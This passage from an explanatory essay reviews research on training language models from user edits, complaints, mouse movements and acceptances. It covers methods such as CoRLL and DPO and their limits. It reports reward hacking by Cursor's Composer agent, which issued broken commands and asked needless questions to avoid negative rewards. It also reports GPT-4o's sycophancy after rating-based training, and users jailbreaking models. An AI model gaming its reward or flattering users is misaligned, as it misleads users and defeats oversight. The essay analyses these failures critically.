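Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. If y is a random sample from the current model, this direction averages to zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. Only the term for ȳ then remains on average, which is the update used in ordinary supervised training.

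This averaging does not require ȳ to be independent of the draft, so it also applies to the early stages of the larger noisy runs, which used a single random draft and skipped no prompts. In those stages, CoRLL's average update was close to imitation of the expert. By the same calculation, dueling feedback amounts to imitating the better of the model's own two drafts. The approximation becomes less accurate as the implicit rewards move apart, but it may explain why the expert's text gave coactive feedback such a large early lead.

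Pan and colleagues also tested their result on an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 12.7 on a benchmark of general conversation. With one set of preferred responses, supervised training raised the score to 18.7 and online DPO to 19.0. With another set, the scores were 35.8 and 37.6.

The 2024 paper lacks an obvious baseline, a model fine-tuned directly on the expert's texts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from comparing ȳ with y and how much from training on ȳ itself. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a summarizer on preferred responses alone and saw no significant improvement. But those responses came from a model much like the one they were training, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a better writer. In later comparisons on simulated edits, Misra and colleagues found that different methods did best in different conditions.

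The dueling baseline also represents only one form of RLHF, online DPO on two random drafts per prompt. In conventional RLHF, a separate reward model can keep scoring new drafts after people stop labelling, and other versions generate many drafts and train on the best. Selecting the best drafts could have narrowed the gap. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues found that the conversation score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 when the preferred responses improved from low to top quality and the rejected ones stayed at the bottom. When the preferred responses stayed at the top and the rejected ones varied, the score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5.

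Tucker and colleagues respond to the complaint about expert text by arguing, reasonably, that user-guided exploration is the point of the method, so a comparison without this advantage would no longer test coactive learning. This justifies giving the learner better text, but the simulated user was unusually convenient in other ways. It improved drafts according to the same reward used to measure success. For summaries and dialogue, the expert and the learner were also both LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a shared base model, so the learner could in principle have copied the expert exactly. By contrast, an employee who edits a reply may know about a refund policy that isn't in the prompt. Such an edit could contain more useful information than the expert's, but it may be harder for the model to learn when to apply it.

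## Do real users provide the signal that the method needs?

An edit shows which text the user prefers and provides a sample answer, and the amount of editing roughly measures how far the draft fell short. Misra and colleagues analysed all three ways of using edits and proved a theorem for each about how many edits a learner needs. The best one depends on the users and the starting model.

Supervised training on the edited text suits users whose edits come close to the ideal text. If the edits fall short of it, collecting more of them will not make up the difference. DPO does not have this limit, but its bound requires the logged pairs to resemble the texts that other candidate models would write. The number of edits that suffices also grows steeply as those models move away from the reference model. If the largest possible implicit reward rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and nothing else changes, that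 number grows almost 900-fold.

The third use is to train the model to minimize the amount of editing. This works best when the amount of editing follows a simple rule and the reference model already writes good responses fairly often. If only one reply is ideal, the bound includes a factor of 100 when the reference model writes that reply 1% of the time, and a factor of 10 when it does so 10% of the time. Misra and colleagues did not test this method, because they found it hard to implement.

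To compare DPO with supervised training, the researchers had Qwen 3 32B play the user and edit Llama 3.1 8B's drafts. The training logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The strong user then edited the trained models' drafts in 200 new tasks, and the researchers averaged the results over three random seeds. The amount of editing is again measured relative to the draft's length, so it can exceed 1.

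| Mean edit cost | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.9455 | 0.9445 | 0.5108 | 0.4923 |
| Supervised training | 0.5377 | 0.9304 | 0.4159 | 0.4539 |
| DPO | 1.0790 | 0.8267 | 0.3365 | 0.3368 |
| Both losses combined | 0.2092 | 0.3586 | 0.3438 | 0.4864 |
| Choice among trained models | 0.2768 | 0.4403 | 0.4202 | 0.3739 |

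The method in the last row keeps the three trained models and picks one for each task. It favours the model whose outputs have needed the least editing so far, but gives extra weight to models it has rarely tried.

DPO did better on emails than on summaries, even after training on the strong user's edits, a result the theory does not predict. Its advantage over supervised training on the weak user's summaries nearly disappeared when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user (0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for supervised training), but DPO kept its lead on emails.

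DPO's cost of 1.0790 does not refute CoRLL, although CoRLL also uses DPO. Misra and colleagues trained on a fixed log in which the untrained model wrote every draft, so the log contained no edits that removed the repetition DPO introduced. CoRLL would collect such edits. But a company with only last year's logs is in the position that Misra and colleagues tested, so their result is still a warning for that company.

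### Describing a preference instead of retraining

The two writing tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Its method learns from edits without changing the model. After each substantial edit, the system prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a numerical representation of the task. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

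With GPT-4 as both writer and simulated user, this reduced editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, compared with no learning. Matching descriptions to tasks was essential. An alternative that learned a single description from the early rounds and applied it everywhere led to 35% more editing of summaries than no learning did. The simulation suited the method because the user's hidden preference was a short list of phrases. An employee's sense of when a customer deserves an apology would be harder to put into such a list.

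Three people also edited a small mixed set of summaries. They left 60% of the summaries based on inferred descriptions unchanged, compared with 77% of those based on the true descriptions. The researchers had told the editors which preference to apply, so the test shows that people can act on such descriptions but gives little evidence of how they edit for their own purposes.

### Complaints in chat logs

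Chat logs record what people do for their own purposes, but the feedback in them comes mostly as follow-up messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections: LMSYS, where people mainly test chatbots, and WildChat, where they mainly use them. In 109 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, such as a request to label the axis of a chart. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

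To find out whether the content of a complaint helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that had drawn complaints, either from the original request alone or with the complaint included. They then used supervised training on the rewrites for two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. On MT-Bench, a test of short questions, including the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons. Vicuna's score with WildChat data rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, including the complaints lowered scores in all four. Mistral's score with the same data fell from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows precise instructions less closely.

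Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is the grading. They planted errors in good answers. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users is missing its condition, so it deletes all users. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated complaint explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the answers with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it.

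The researchers next selected the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better, without showing it the complaint. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of Qwen's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. When the error was the only difference, it almost always preferred the original answer to the corrupted copy. It apparently missed errors when the answers also differed in other ways, particularly errors that a model of similar ability had failed to find on its own.

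Real complaints also seemed to help, raising the success rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. This evidence is weaker because success meant that a model judged the new answer to have addressed the complaint, which favours an answer written with knowledge of the complaint. The judge's verdicts also agreed poorly with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

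Liu and colleagues' results support part of the criticism. The reward model that compared their rewrites picked the versions informed by feedback only 19% of the time when it was not given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Grading without the complaint therefore hid much of what the feedback had contributed, but even grading with it showed no advantage over starting afresh. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, so they have not shown that better grading would reverse the losses on WildBench.

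The dispute also matters for edits, because an automated judge cannot determine which version is right without the policy behind an employee's correction.

Some feedback also applies only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classed only 47.9% as relevant to anyone asking the same question. The rest were personal, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A system that trains a separate model for each user can learn from both kinds, but one that pools edits from many users has to tell them apart.

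### Reading, clicking and copying

Some researchers infer preferences from behaviour that produces no text. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowd workers as they read chatbot answers, and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, a reward model given only the text predicted the worker's choice 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further into them.

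The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the parts they later tested the model on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on predicted preferences, using a variant of DPO. On a judge's ten-point scale, training on predictions that used mouse data without gaze improved the answers by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone and 0.11 for the workers' explicit labels. This doesn't show that mouse movements are better than labels, because the training on labels used a different version of DPO that ignored confidence. The reward model had also learned from explicit labels how to interpret the mouse movements.

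Mouse data can therefore reduce the number of labels needed. But language models wrote both answers on the screen, so this is still dueling feedback, collected with less effort.

Clicks and copies raise a different problem, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express in a short formula:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, and Y is 1 if the system observes an action such as copying. A copy implies that the user liked the response. A user who doesn't copy may have disliked the response or merely had no reason to copy anything, so the data contain no certain negatives.

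They also suffer from selection bias, because users act on some kinds of responses more often than others. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual replies they like. The copying rates are then 30% and 3%. If the system treats every uncopied response as a failure, factual answers will appear ten times as successful, even though users liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied casual replies.

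Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate Y* and another to estimate T, and use both to estimate the probability that the user liked an uncopied response. They prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because getting the probabilities right takes more information than the copying rate. A copying rate of 30% could come from users who like 60% of answers and copy half of those, or from users who like 30% and copy all of those. The researchers tested the method on implicit feedback simulated from datasets of explicit ratings, so its success there doesn't establish that it can recover what real users think.

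Edits suffer less from the first problem, since every edit comes with a draft that the user rejected. Selection bias remains a problem. If employees correct only the replies to important customers, the model learns little about replies to the others. An unedited draft may also fall far short, and that shortfall counts as slack in the theory.

### Training on acceptances

Some software companies already train on what their users accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a tool that predicts a programmer's next change to their code. The company, Cursor, trains the tool with reinforcement learning on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and the tool handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to Cursor, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the old version,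 programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and gained mainly by seeing fewer they didn't want.

Rejections are harder to observe than acceptances. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. A good suggestion would therefore get a negative score if the programmer spent eleven seconds checking it.

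Cursor has also applied the approach to Composer, an AI agent that makes larger changes to code. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company turns real interactions into rewards and releases a retrained version every five hours. It tracks how often the agent's changes stay in the code, among other measures, which is close to measuring whether users edited them. For Composer 1.5, that measure improved by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

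These gains are modest, and the training also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off changes by asking unnecessary questions. A system that minimizes editing could learn similar behavior, because it can reduce editing by giving users less to edit. CoRLL has no such direct incentive, since an unedited draft gives it no training pair.

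Like CoRLL, Cursor's methods use feedback on a recently updated model. They score the model's own output by whether the programmer accepts it or keeps the change, whereas CoRLL would also train on the code that the programmer wrote instead.

### Whose preferences, and at what cost?

If edits are useful for training, companies have a reason to collect more of them. In their impact statement, Tucker and colleagues say users should understand that a company may use their data for personalization. Edited replies to complaints can contain names, account details and medical or financial facts. Models trained by ordinary text prediction can memorize such details and repeat them to others, and Tucker and colleagues leave open whether models trained with DPO do the same. Chang and colleagues worry that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

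Tucker and colleagues also expect passive data collection to favour large companies, which have more users. Better models may then attract even more users, and a new competitor cannot easily match feedback from hundreds of millions of daily requests.

Personalization can also remove safety features. Developers test a model before release, but Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may invalidate the results. If every customer has a separately trained model, testing each one thoroughly becomes impractical. A written description of preferences leaves the tested weights unchanged, and people can read and correct it. It can still contain harmful instructions, but a company can at least check for them.

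The goal itself is a deeper problem, because R* counts only what is good for the user, who is not always the person the response affects. Suppose an employee who wants fewer appeals deletes a sentence telling customers that they can appeal a refused refund. By the standard of R*, this is an excellent edit that a coactive learner should imitate, and low regret would mean only that the system served the employee.

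Users' approval can reward plainly harmful behaviour too. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from users who were trying to "jailbreak" a model (get it to break its safety rules) and praised it when it complied.

Even when users are the only people affected, what they approve of may not be good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably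 amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

The usual checks missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

Thumbs-up ratings are explicit feedback, so the episode is not direct evidence about edits. Someone editing a business letter has a practical reason to delete flattery that would embarrass the company. But someone who asks for advice about a quarrel doesn't have to send the reply to anyone, and has little reason to correct it if it takes their side. The lack of edits would then hide the same fault that the ratings encouraged.

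Edits, like ratings, also reflect short-term judgments. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. An edit shows what someone thought of a text when they sent it, before they knew how the customer would respond. OpenAI could balance ratings against other rewards, such as those for accuracy and safety. CoRLL balances the user's preferences only against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which limits both good and bad changes.
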